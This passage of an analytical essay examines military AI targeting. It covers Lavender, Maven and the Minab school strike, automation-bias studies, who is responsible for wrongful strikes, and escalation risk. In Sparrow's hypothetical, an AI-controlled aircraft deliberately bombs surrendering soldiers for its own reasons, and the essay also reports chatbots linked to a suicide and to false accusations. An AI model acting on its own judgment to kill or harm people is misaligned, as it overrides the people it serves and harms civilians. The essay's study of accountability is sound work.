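According to the investigation, the 10% came from checking a sample of people whom Lavender had marked. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly listed, far fewer than the invented example suggests. But the rate depends on what the checkers counted as membership of an armed group and on the military's threshold score, which the officers said changed. A lower threshold adds weaker cases, so the error rate from an early sample may not hold later.

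The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of "confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" (quoted in Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, argued that such tools are only a very preliminary part of the process and that more careful checks follow. In a statement in The Conversation, the military said its rules require analysts to verify each target independently. The same article cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

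These accounts are partly compatible. An army can require an independent examination while busy officers spend 20 seconds on it, and officers can use a database as a target list even if it is officially only a starting point. Records of how long reviewers spent and how often they rejected a target would settle much of the argument, but they are not public. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points out that evaluations of Lavender and Gospel are not public either. The officers' account is hard to dismiss because it is specific and comes from several insiders, but the scale of the practice remains unproven.

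### AI in the Iran war and the Minab school strike

There is better official confirmation that the United States used AI in its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. On March 11, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which oversees US forces in the Middle East, said in a video briefing that troops were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data in seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That is about one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to review each target because staff draw up lists of fixed sites before a war begins.

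The software's contribution to each strike is less clear. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes, but "supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to showing it on a map. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither figure shows how many suggestions people rejected.

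The most closely studied mistake happened that same morning, when US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts are higher, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 it became a separate school, with its own fence and entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls.

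The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labeled the school as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command reportedly produced the coordinates from those records without checking current imagery. A legal review that relied on the same records would not have exposed the mistake. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, although the US government rejects the mission's findings. If the mission is right, the missiles worked properly and the error was in choosing the target.

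Accounts of AI's role differ. In March officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, as did the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Bloomberg later reported, citing people involved in the internal review, that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes that investigation, which also found that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. According to a Los Angeles Times report described by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but staff missed the note because the military's systems were not connected.

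These accounts are compatible. People left a false label in a database, the software passed it along, and other people accepted it. Just Security warns that the software may have "laundered" the old error by making it look like the result of new analysis. All of this rests on statements from anonymous officials, since the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October.

Such a mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners relied on an outdated map. An article in Lawfare argues that the problem in Minab was also a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, rather than the use of AI. That is probably right about what caused the error. But a flawed process does more damage when software helps it handle more targets, and a reviewer who thinks the software has already checked a site has less reason to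 look at a recent photograph.

Nobody outside the military can calculate how often US strikes in Iran hit the wrong target. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions. According to Airwars, Cooper denied that US munitions were involved in any of these cases except the Minab school. Israel was also bombing Iran, so Cooper may well be right, but others can't confirm the denial unless the evidence for it is made public.

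### Why more lawful targets can mean more lawful deaths

Even a system that never picked an unlawful target could increase civilian deaths, because the rule of proportionality applies to each attack separately and doesn't limit total deaths across a war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a commander expects each strike on an enemy command post to kill three civilians and reasonably judges that acceptable. If analysts find 20 command posts, striking them all will kill about 60 civilians. If software finds 200 and the commander makes the same judgment about each, the strikes will kill about 600.

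Sullivan says AI allowed the Israeli military to go from finding 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, gave those numbers in 2023 when describing a system that Israel used in its 2021 war there. He said the military attacked about half of the targets it found.

The argument has limits. Later targets are often less valuable than earlier ones, so the same three expected deaths may be excessive for the two-hundredth command post. Armies also run short of missiles and aircraft. Additional Protocol I requires attackers who can choose between targets of similar value to pick the one that endangers civilians least, and a longer list gives them more options. These limits matter little if an army has enough bombs to strike every target on the list and values even minor targets highly. The +972 investigation alleged that Israeli officers could accept 15 or 20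 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter. The Israeli military says it assesses each strike individually and does not use such categories.

A better reviewer cannot solve this problem, because every approval may be correct. To limit total civilian deaths, a government would have to set a policy stricter than the law, such as a lower limit on expected civilian deaths per strike or a requirement for senior approval as the total rises.

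### Experiments on automation bias

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew the gauges were reliable and could see that the gauges contradicted the aid.

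In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, tested a decision closer to targeting. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as hostile or not, then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to identify it. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They reversed their choice most of the time when the robot disagreed. Their answers were right about 70% of the time at first but only about 50% after the robot's advice, which is no better than chance. The participants were not soldiers, and they could check the robot's opinion only against their memory of a briefly seen image, whereas a trained analyst can look at the picture again if there is time.

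People's experience with AI affects how much they trust its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Giving everyone in an army a short introduction to AI could therefore increase automation bias.

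Experiments with military personnel are rarer. In a study published in 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel use a simulator to redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight to new targets. Performance and situational awareness deteriorated significantly at 16 missiles. The study measured overload, not automation bias, but overloaded people have less time to question a machine.

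Telling people how reliable an aid is may help them judge when to rely on it. In a 2009 study by Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands, 24 people used an imperfect aid to tell friendly soldiers from enemies in a simulation, and those who knew its error rate relied on it more appropriately. Targeting staff can be told their system's error rate only if somebody has measured it under the conditions in which they use the system.

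### Using AI to catch mistakes

Misidentification caused about half of the civilian harm incidents in the military research that Sullivan cites, so software that reduced it could save many lives. Larry Lewis, a CNA researcher who has studied the causes of more than 1,000 civilian harm incidents, makes this case in War on the Rocks' *AI Safety*. Lewis suggests using AI to recognize hospitals in images and to watch a target area for changes that would raise the expected civilian harm. These proposals address real causes, but studying why people made mistakes can't show that the software would have prevented them.

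The Minab strike looks like a mistake that such software could have caught, since the fence and separate entrances were visible in satellite imagery and the school had had an online presence for years. After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. It still cannot correct the official databases by itself. No public results show whether the changes have prevented any mistaken strikes.

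The little outside evidence about Maven's effect on civilians is discouraging. Shabibi's analysis for Airwars found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and no evidence that the software reduced it. But the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, which could by itself explain the increase, and the number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified. In February 2024 a Central Command official said publicly for the first time that Maven had helped identify the targets of particular strikes, in Iraq and Syria. Airwars reports that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes. One set of strikes is far too little evidence to show whether human analysts alone would have done better or worse.

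Software that looks for reasons not to strike has an advantage over software that looks for targets. If it wrongly warns that a barracks might be a school, the result is usually a delay while someone checks, and a reviewer who trusts it too much will be too cautious. The danger is that reviewers may treat the lack of a warning as clearance, much as the students in the cockpit experiment missed events that their aid did not announce. Somebody would still have to look at a current photograph of every target, including those the software did not flag.

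## Who answers for a wrongful strike

After a mistaken strike, people want to know who is to blame, whether anyone committed a crime, who will pay compensation, and who has to explain what happened. The answer to each question can be a different person, or no one. For example, a company may owe compensation for a harm that was no one's fault, and an officer may have to explain a decision to investigators who then find nothing wrong with it.

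On August 29, 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Human analysts had watched the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for about eight hours and mistaken him for a terrorist. The Air Force's inspector general attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of law. The Pentagon offered condolence payments and disciplined nobody. Any accountability gap that AI creates should be compared with the one that already exists in cases like this, where people made the mistake.

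### The responsibility gap

The idea that learning machines leave nobody to blame goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from a common view that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user through the instructions. A user who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

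A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The maker could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and neither could the building's owner. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept harms for which it cannot fairly blame anyone.

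The argument only partly fits today's military AI. A large language model usually stops learning when its training ends, so testers can study the same version that analysts will use. They can't predict every answer, but they can measure how often the answers are wrong. Matthias anticipated this point and dismissed it, arguing that good average performance doesn't rule out a particular error and so doesn't help decide who is responsible for one. Much of the later debate has been about whether he was right.

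*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) bases a case against autonomous weapons on the same gap. In its example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it. An army that kills without meeting this condition treats its enemies like vermin and doesn't let their relatives know who killed them and why. Accidents will sometimes leave nobody responsible, but an army should not use a weapon that typically does so.

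Sparrow then considers who could be responsible for the bombing:

- The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience can also make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
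- The commander who fires artillery is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. But a weapon that really chooses its own targets is more than an inaccurate shell, and the more it decides, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its decisions.
- The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, and punishment involves suffering. A machine whose suffering mattered in that way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would defeat the purpose.

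If none of the three can justly be held responsible, then using the weapon is wrong under the first premise. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions to escape their commanders' control but are too young to be held responsible for what they do.

The argument applies only to a machine with a similar degree of independence, and no weapon publicly known to be in use clearly has it. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank has made a recognition error. Sparrow accepts that the comparison with artillery may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, in which case the commander remains responsible.

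Sparrow's argument is also relevant to decision-support systems. He thinks requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but a version of it returns when that person depends on an AI's judgment. His example is a fighter pilot who has seconds to act and fires at an icon that a computer has labeled as an enemy. An officer who approves a target from Maven after 45 seconds is in a similar position.

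### Commanders and the risks they accept

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) replies that Sparrow and Matthias look for control in the wrong place. On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome happens if the commander gives the order and doesn't happen otherwise.

Suppose a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander controls whether the drone puts anyone in the region at risk, but not whether it bombs one particular truck, since in a slightly different situation it might have bombed another truck or none. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who has two captives and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. Nobody would excuse the killer for not controlling which captive dies.

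This is a good answer to Matthias. If commanders are responsible for the risks they take, average performance matters a great deal, because it shows how large those risks are.

As Himmelreich acknowledges, the reply shows that a commander must answer for the decision, which may include apologizing, but not that the commander deserves blame. If a mountain rescue chief sends rangers to save an injured climber and a ranger dies, the chief owes everyone an explanation but may have done nothing wrong. Blame depends on what the chief knew and whether the risk was reasonable.

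The reply also covers only commanders who can choose whether to use the system. Hegseth's January strategy pressed the whole department to adopt AI quickly, and a captain whose headquarters runs on Maven can hardly opt out. In that case, the senior officials who chose to adopt the system bear most of the responsibility for the general risk, while the captain remains responsible for how carefully each target is checked. In *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, Wood (2024) argues that some person is almost always obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a military system, and this is probably true of every system in use now.

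A commander can't weigh an error rate that nobody has measured, and four of the ten Pentagon projects in the GAO survey had not identified any risks in operational use. Not knowing is a weak excuse for an official who fielded the system without asking, but a better one for an officer who was assured that it worked.

### When many people contribute to a mistake

Oimann's (2023) review of this debate, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, attributes part of the disagreement to people confusing responsibility gaps with the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible. Several of those people may each be responsible for a part of the harm, whereas in a true responsibility gap no one is responsible.

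The Minab school strike looks like a case of many hands. If the press reports are right, the failures included an outdated database label and staff who trusted Maven too much. A person or an office was behind each failure, but no single failure would have destroyed the school.

Armies already divide responsibility by rank, and Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that this chain of command solves Sparrow's problem. The general who sets the rules for strikes would answer for the rules, and the officer who approves a target would answer for the approval. This works if each person's duties are clear, but it works badly if the approving officer thinks the software has checked the site while the software's managers think the officer will check it.

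Another possibility is to hold the whole group responsible. Taylor, a philosopher at Stockholm University, examined several theories of collective responsibility in 2024 and found them "of limited use" for filling the gap. Some did not apply to the AI cases, and others applied but left many of the problems associated with having nobody responsible. That seems right for blame and punishment, since no one can imprison an entire command, and blame that falls on everyone gives each person little reason to take more care. But Taylor underestimates what collective responsibility can do for compensation and explanation, because an institution can pay victims, publish an investigation and change its procedures even if no individual deserves punishment.

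### Deaths that may be nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Simpson and Müller think Kony and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the deaths of the people those children killed. They argue that giving a weapon to someone who can't use it properly is negligent, and that giving one to a nearly autonomous robot that can't use it properly would be too.

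Simpson and Müller think that engineered systems can cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a certain load and a certain flood. If it collapses because a truck driver ignored the weight limit or the builder put too much sand in the concrete, that person is to blame. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, it may be no one's fault, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. Even when no one is to blame for a harm, the victims may be owed compensation. For example, the maker of a malaria drug that rarely causes hallucinations may owe it to the patients who have them, even if selling the drug is justified.

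They set two conditions for autonomous weapons. An army that uses such weapons must expose civilians to less risk of wrongful death than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. They expect some autonomous weapons to meet both conditions, though they call it "a deep and difficult question" whether such weapons are likely to make civilians safer.

Greater accuracy alone would not meet the first condition. Suppose an army carries out 50 strikes a week and 10% of them hit the wrong people. New software halves the error rate to 5% but lets the army carry out 500 strikes a week. Wrongful strikes rise from 5 to 25 a week, so civilians are worse off even though each strike is less likely to be a mistake.

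The tolerance argument therefore sets a demanding standard. Before a government can call a death the unavoidable result of a sufficiently safe system, it has to know the risk with and without the system. Simpson and Müller also want public authorities to regulate these weapons, and blame them if they don't. No government has published the figures outsiders would need to apply the test to Maven, Lavender or any autonomous weapon.

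### State responsibility and Iran Air Flight 655

Under international law, a state can owe compensation even if no individual has been found guilty. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land war, to which the United States belongs, requires a state that violates its rules to compensate for the harm, and makes the state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. Additional Protocol I has a similar rule. Both apply whether an analyst, a general or software introduced the error.

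On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's Aegis system, which tracked aircraft and helped direct missiles, correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The Navy disciplined none of them. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims but did not admit legal responsibility.

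So the families received money even though no court decided who was at fault. But they waited almost eight years and needed their government to bring the case, because individuals can't sue in that court. The court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority in some form. A state has a duty to compensate only if it broke the law, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaks the law. The US government rejects the UN mission's findings on Minab, so a settlement for those families seems unlikely any time soon.

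### Why mistaken strikes rarely lead to criminal charges

Some cases would be easy for a criminal court. As Oimann points out, a programmer who deliberately makes a weapon target civilians, or an operator who uses one for an unlawful attack, has used it as a tool for a crime. Cases are hard when people die but nobody acted intentionally or carelessly.

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, and software doesn't have one. According to Rethinking SLIC, a research project on secondary liability for international crimes, this may also protect commanders. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, so it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A general who knowingly ignored a soldier's murder of prisoners can go to prison, but if an autonomous weapon killed them instead, a court may find that no one committed the underlying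 crime. Prosecutors could still charge a commander who intended the weapon to kill the prisoners.

Most wrongful strikes are mistakes, with or without AI. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew thought it was firing at a different building, which the Taliban had seized. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime, reasoning that they had not meant to hit a hospital. Military law also has lesser offenses that can cover carelessness, such as dereliction of duty. Prosecutors could use these against an officer who approved targets without looking at them, though the case would be weak if the officer's superiors had set the pace of approvals.

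### A lawsuit over a chatbot

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it. One of her claims was product liability. Under the strictest form of this law, the injured person must show that the product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

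It was unclear whether a chatbot counts as a product, since courts have often treated words and ideas differently from physical goods. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case continue, treating the app as a product for complaints about its design but not for complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

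Adam Raine's parents also accuse OpenAI of defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that Raine misused ChatGPT. Causation is hard to prove in a suicide, and companies win some chatbot cases. In 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement.

Even so, the families knew which company had made the product, could read many of the conversations, and could ask a court to order the company to hand over its internal documents.

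### A lawsuit over a strike

Suppose the parents of a child who died at Minab hire an American lawyer. The obvious defendant is the US government, but sovereign immunity prevents people from suing a government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many injuries caused by careless federal employees, with exceptions for the combatant activities of the armed forces in wartime and for injuries suffered in foreign countries. Either exception would defeat the parents' claim.

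The parents could try to sue the officer who approved the strike. American courts once allowed similar claims. In 1804 the Supreme Court ordered a Navy captain, George Little, to pay for a Danish ship he had seized under orders, because the orders went beyond what Congress had authorized. Since 1988, however, a federal law has generally made the United States the defendant, instead of the employee, when someone sues over acts within the scope of the job, so the parents would again face the government's immunity.

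The remaining option is to hold the companies that made the software responsible. Families of the Flight 655 victims sued both the government and the makers of Aegis, but a federal appeals court rejected all their claims in 1992. It applied the combatant-activities exception to the government and extended similar protection to the companies, even though the exception doesn't mention them.

The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) greatly narrowed that protection. Fluor, a contractor at an American base in Afghanistan, employed a man who was secretly working for the Taliban. In 2016 he built a bomb on the base and blew himself up, killing five people and severely injuring a soldier, Winston Hencely. The Army blamed Fluor's poor supervision, and Hencely sued the company. A lower court dismissed the case because it arose from combat under military command. The Supreme Court disagreed,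 six to three, reasoning that the exception protects the government's own decisions about combat and that a contractor can't use it to escape liability for conduct the military neither ordered nor authorized.

The Court also reviewed the government contractor defense, which it had set out in *Boyle* (1988). In that case, a Marine pilot drowned in a crashed helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. The defense protects a manufacturer if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government about the dangers it knew of. The defense generally doesn't apply to a stock model, or to a defect that the specifications didn't cover.

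AI companies with consumer products may have less legal protection than traditional arms makers. A supplier that builds a targeting tool to the Pentagon's detailed specifications has a good chance of using the government contractor defense, but one that sells the military roughly the same frontier model it sells everyone else may not, because such a model resembles stock equipment. No court has decided the question for AI.

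The Minab parents would still have a much harder case than Hencely, an American soldier who had an Army report blaming the defendant. They would have to show that the supplier owed a duty to people hit in an attack and that a defect in its software caused the deaths. The supplier could reply that the false label came from the government and that an officer decided to strike.

They would also need evidence, which the government can withhold under the state secrets privilege. In the leading case, three widows sued over the 1948 crash of a B-29 bomber, and the Air Force refused to release its accident report, saying it would reveal secret equipment. The Supreme Court accepted the refusal in 1953 without looking at the report. Nearly 50 years later, a victim's daughter found a declassified copy, which described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret.

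In his *Hencely* dissent, Justice Samuel Alito gave reasons for these rules, warning that lawyers would demand sensitive documents and question commanders about wartime decisions, and that juries would end up judging military policy. An August 2026 Congressional Research Service summary notes that Congress could restore contractors' protection, as it has done for companies that help test atomic weapons. Until it does, contractors will probably adjust their prices for risky work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). Some of that financial pressure could improve safety if insurers start asking for test results.

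The parents' last hope would be a voluntary payment from the Pentagon, which sometimes gives money to civilians it has harmed as an expression of sympathy, without admitting fault. Nobody has a right to such a payment, and no court can increase it. After Kunduz, the Pentagon paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each injured.

### How much of the gap comes from AI

The payment gap existed long before AI. The exceptions that would defeat the Minab parents' claims date from 1946, and the Flight 655 families lost in court when the software involved was far simpler. Removing all AI from military targeting would hardly change the parents' legal position.

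The gap in criminal liability also mostly predates AI, but AI could widen it. An officer who honestly believes that a school is a barracks generally lacks the intent that a war crime requires, whether the belief came from a colleague or a program. If software produces more of these false beliefs, more deaths will count as honest mistakes. An autonomous weapon that killed prisoners when no human wanted it to would create a new kind of gap, though that case is still hypothetical.

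AI most affects how well investigators can explain a strike, sometimes for the better. They can ask an analyst why a building looked suspicious, though the analyst may be wrong or lie. A language model can also produce an explanation, but it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. The model may also no longer be available, because the Pentagon wants to replace its models quickly and an investigation can take months. But software can record exactly what it displayed and when.

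### Logs, war torts and named commanders

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon research center in Hawaii, argues that human decisions in combat were never transparent, because fear, haste and faulty memory affect them. It argues that AI can make commanders more accountable by recording the information that people considered and the options they rejected. Flight 655 supports this argument. Investigators used Aegis's recorded data to establish that the airliner had been climbing, which contradicted what some of the ship's crew remembered.

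A useful log would have to cover the people as well as the software. It should record which version of the model ran, what data it used, what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and how often that reviewer rejected a target. The military should also keep that version of the model so that investigators can rerun it. These records would help investigators distinguish a careless reviewer from one with an impossible workload. They would do little for accountability if only the unit that carried out the strike could read them, so an inspector general or a congressional committee would need access.

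In a 2016 article, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed closing the payment gap by making states liable for "war torts" when autonomous weapons cause serious violations of the law of armed conflict, even if no person intended the harm or was careless. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof later extended the idea to civilian harm in war more generally.

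The broader version is better because if states owed compensation only for autonomous weapons, a military could avoid paying by having someone click "approve" on every target. Victims also suffer the same losses whichever weapon is used. An army whose AI spared civilians would have fewer claims to pay, which weakens the objection that payments might discourage armies from using such AI. A more serious concern is that a rich state might treat compensation as a fee for carelessness, which is one reason to keep criminal penalties as well. The main obstacle is political, since states would have to agree to pay for harms they can now mostly ignore, and no treaty requires them to.

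A third proposal is to name one commander as responsible for each system or strike. Army rules already make commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do, so this would add little by itself. It could even do harm by creating what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Sparrow worried about a similar unfairness.

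Holding a named commander responsible would be a safeguard if the commander had enough power. The commander would need to be able to see the system's error rates, limit the number of targets per hour, and suspend the system without permission from above. A commander who had those powers and let reviewers spend 20 seconds on each target could fairly take the blame for the result. If superiors overruled the commander, the record should name them as responsible instead.

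## How AI could make a crisis escalate

Investigators may need months to establish who was responsible for a mistaken strike, but a rival state can retaliate within hours. A government that sees a missile or drone coming has to guess why it was launched, and in a crisis it will tend to assume the worst. Consumer AI has no real counterpart to this risk, because no opponent mistakes a chatbot's bad advice for an attack and prepares to strike back.

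Iran's leaders called the downing of Flight 655 deliberate, although the American crew had made a mistake. The incident did not lead to a wider war. About two weeks later Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq, and some historians think its leaders took the shooting as a sign that the United States was about to join the war against them. Acting on a misreading of an accident is dangerous, even though it can lead a government to back down as well as to escalate.

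### Less time to decide

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can take less than half that time. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reviews the argument that newer weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, leave even less time to respond. In 2019 two American defense writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system that could retaliate even if a first strike crippled its command network.

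The Soviet Union built something similar during the Cold War, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Such a system could calm a crisis, because leaders who are sure their country can retaliate don't have to launch at the first warning, but a fault in it could be catastrophic.

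AI can also affect how much time leaders have to decide, even if it has no part in the launch decision. Software that sorts satellite data in seconds gives leaders more minutes to think, provided that the enemy moves no faster than before. If both sides use AI to plan and strike faster, leaders lose that extra time.

### False warnings

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and soon four more (World Economic Forum, 2018). Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket flames.

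Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have launched if Petrov had reported an attack. But his doubts were valuable because they drew on information the satellite system did not use, including a second sensor and an idea of what a real attack would look like. He also knew that the system was new and had been rushed into service. An officer whose system has been right for ten years has less reason to doubt it, and may trust it as readily as the students in the cockpit experiment trusted their aid.

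Software can also distort slower judgments about what a rival intends. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz note that officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. This contributed to a scare later in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. A modern model could use far more data, but there are few real nuclear attacks to train it on.

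The best argument for AI in early warning is that it could make false alarms rarer. Software that recognized sunlight on clouds would have spared Petrov the decision. AI can also compare many sensors at once, which should help it catch real attacks. Leaders who trust their warning system have less reason to act on an ambiguous signal. In *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin sees other opportunities in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, but he wants people to keep making the critical decisions.

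### A small model of false alarms

Whether better warning makes a crisis safer depends on how people respond to it. Suppose a warning system produces *n* false alarms a year, and a person checks each one and wrongly takes it for real with probability *p*. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken response in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| False alarms a year | Failure rate per check | Yearly chance of at least one mistaken response |
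|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |

If new software cuts the false alarms from 20 to 5 and people check them as carefully as before, the yearly risk falls from 18% to 5%. But if people come to trust the software and their failure rate rises to 5%, the risk goes up to 23%. With these numbers, the software lowers the risk only if the failure rate stays below about 4%.

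A second check greatly reduces the risk if it is independent of the first. If two people each have a 5% chance of misjudging a false alarm, and a response requires both to be wrong, the chance of at least one mistaken response to 20 false alarms falls from 64% to 5%. The benefit is much smaller if both people look at the same screen, because whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other.

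The model leaves out that some alarms are more convincing than others, and that people believe them more readily when they already expect an attack. Petrov's alarm came at a very tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. The model also leaves out the risk of dismissing a real attack. A mistaken response need not start a war, since it may be only a higher state of alert or a shot at a drone. The United States and the Soviet Union had several serious nuclear false alarms without launching anything, so the model's failure rates are much too high for nuclear launches. They are more plausible for small incidents, where people have to check many alarms quickly.

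### Machines reacting to machines

In 2011 two sellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a biology textbook about flies. One program kept its price just below the other seller's, while the other kept its price about 27% above the first. Although neither program malfunctioned, each round of changes raised both prices by roughly 27%, and the book ended up costing more than $23 million.

Armed forces could create a similar loop. For example, one side's drones might move closer whenever they detect a new radar signal, while the other side's software switches on more radars whenever drones approach. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they could produce what looks like preparation for an attack before any officer on either side has made a decision.

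Civilian systems have had serious failures of this kind too. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. An exchange then automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, which helped prices largely recover that day. Two hostile armies have no shared institution that can pause both their systems. Each could build a pause into its own systems, but would worry that the enemy would attack during it.

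### Accidents that are hard to explain

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three people. The accidents did not start a fight between allies, who could talk to each other and had no reason to suspect an attack.

Rivals can also show restraint. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, which did not fire back. India admitted the accident two days later and eventually dismissed three officers for not following procedures. It helped that the missile was unarmed and killed nobody.

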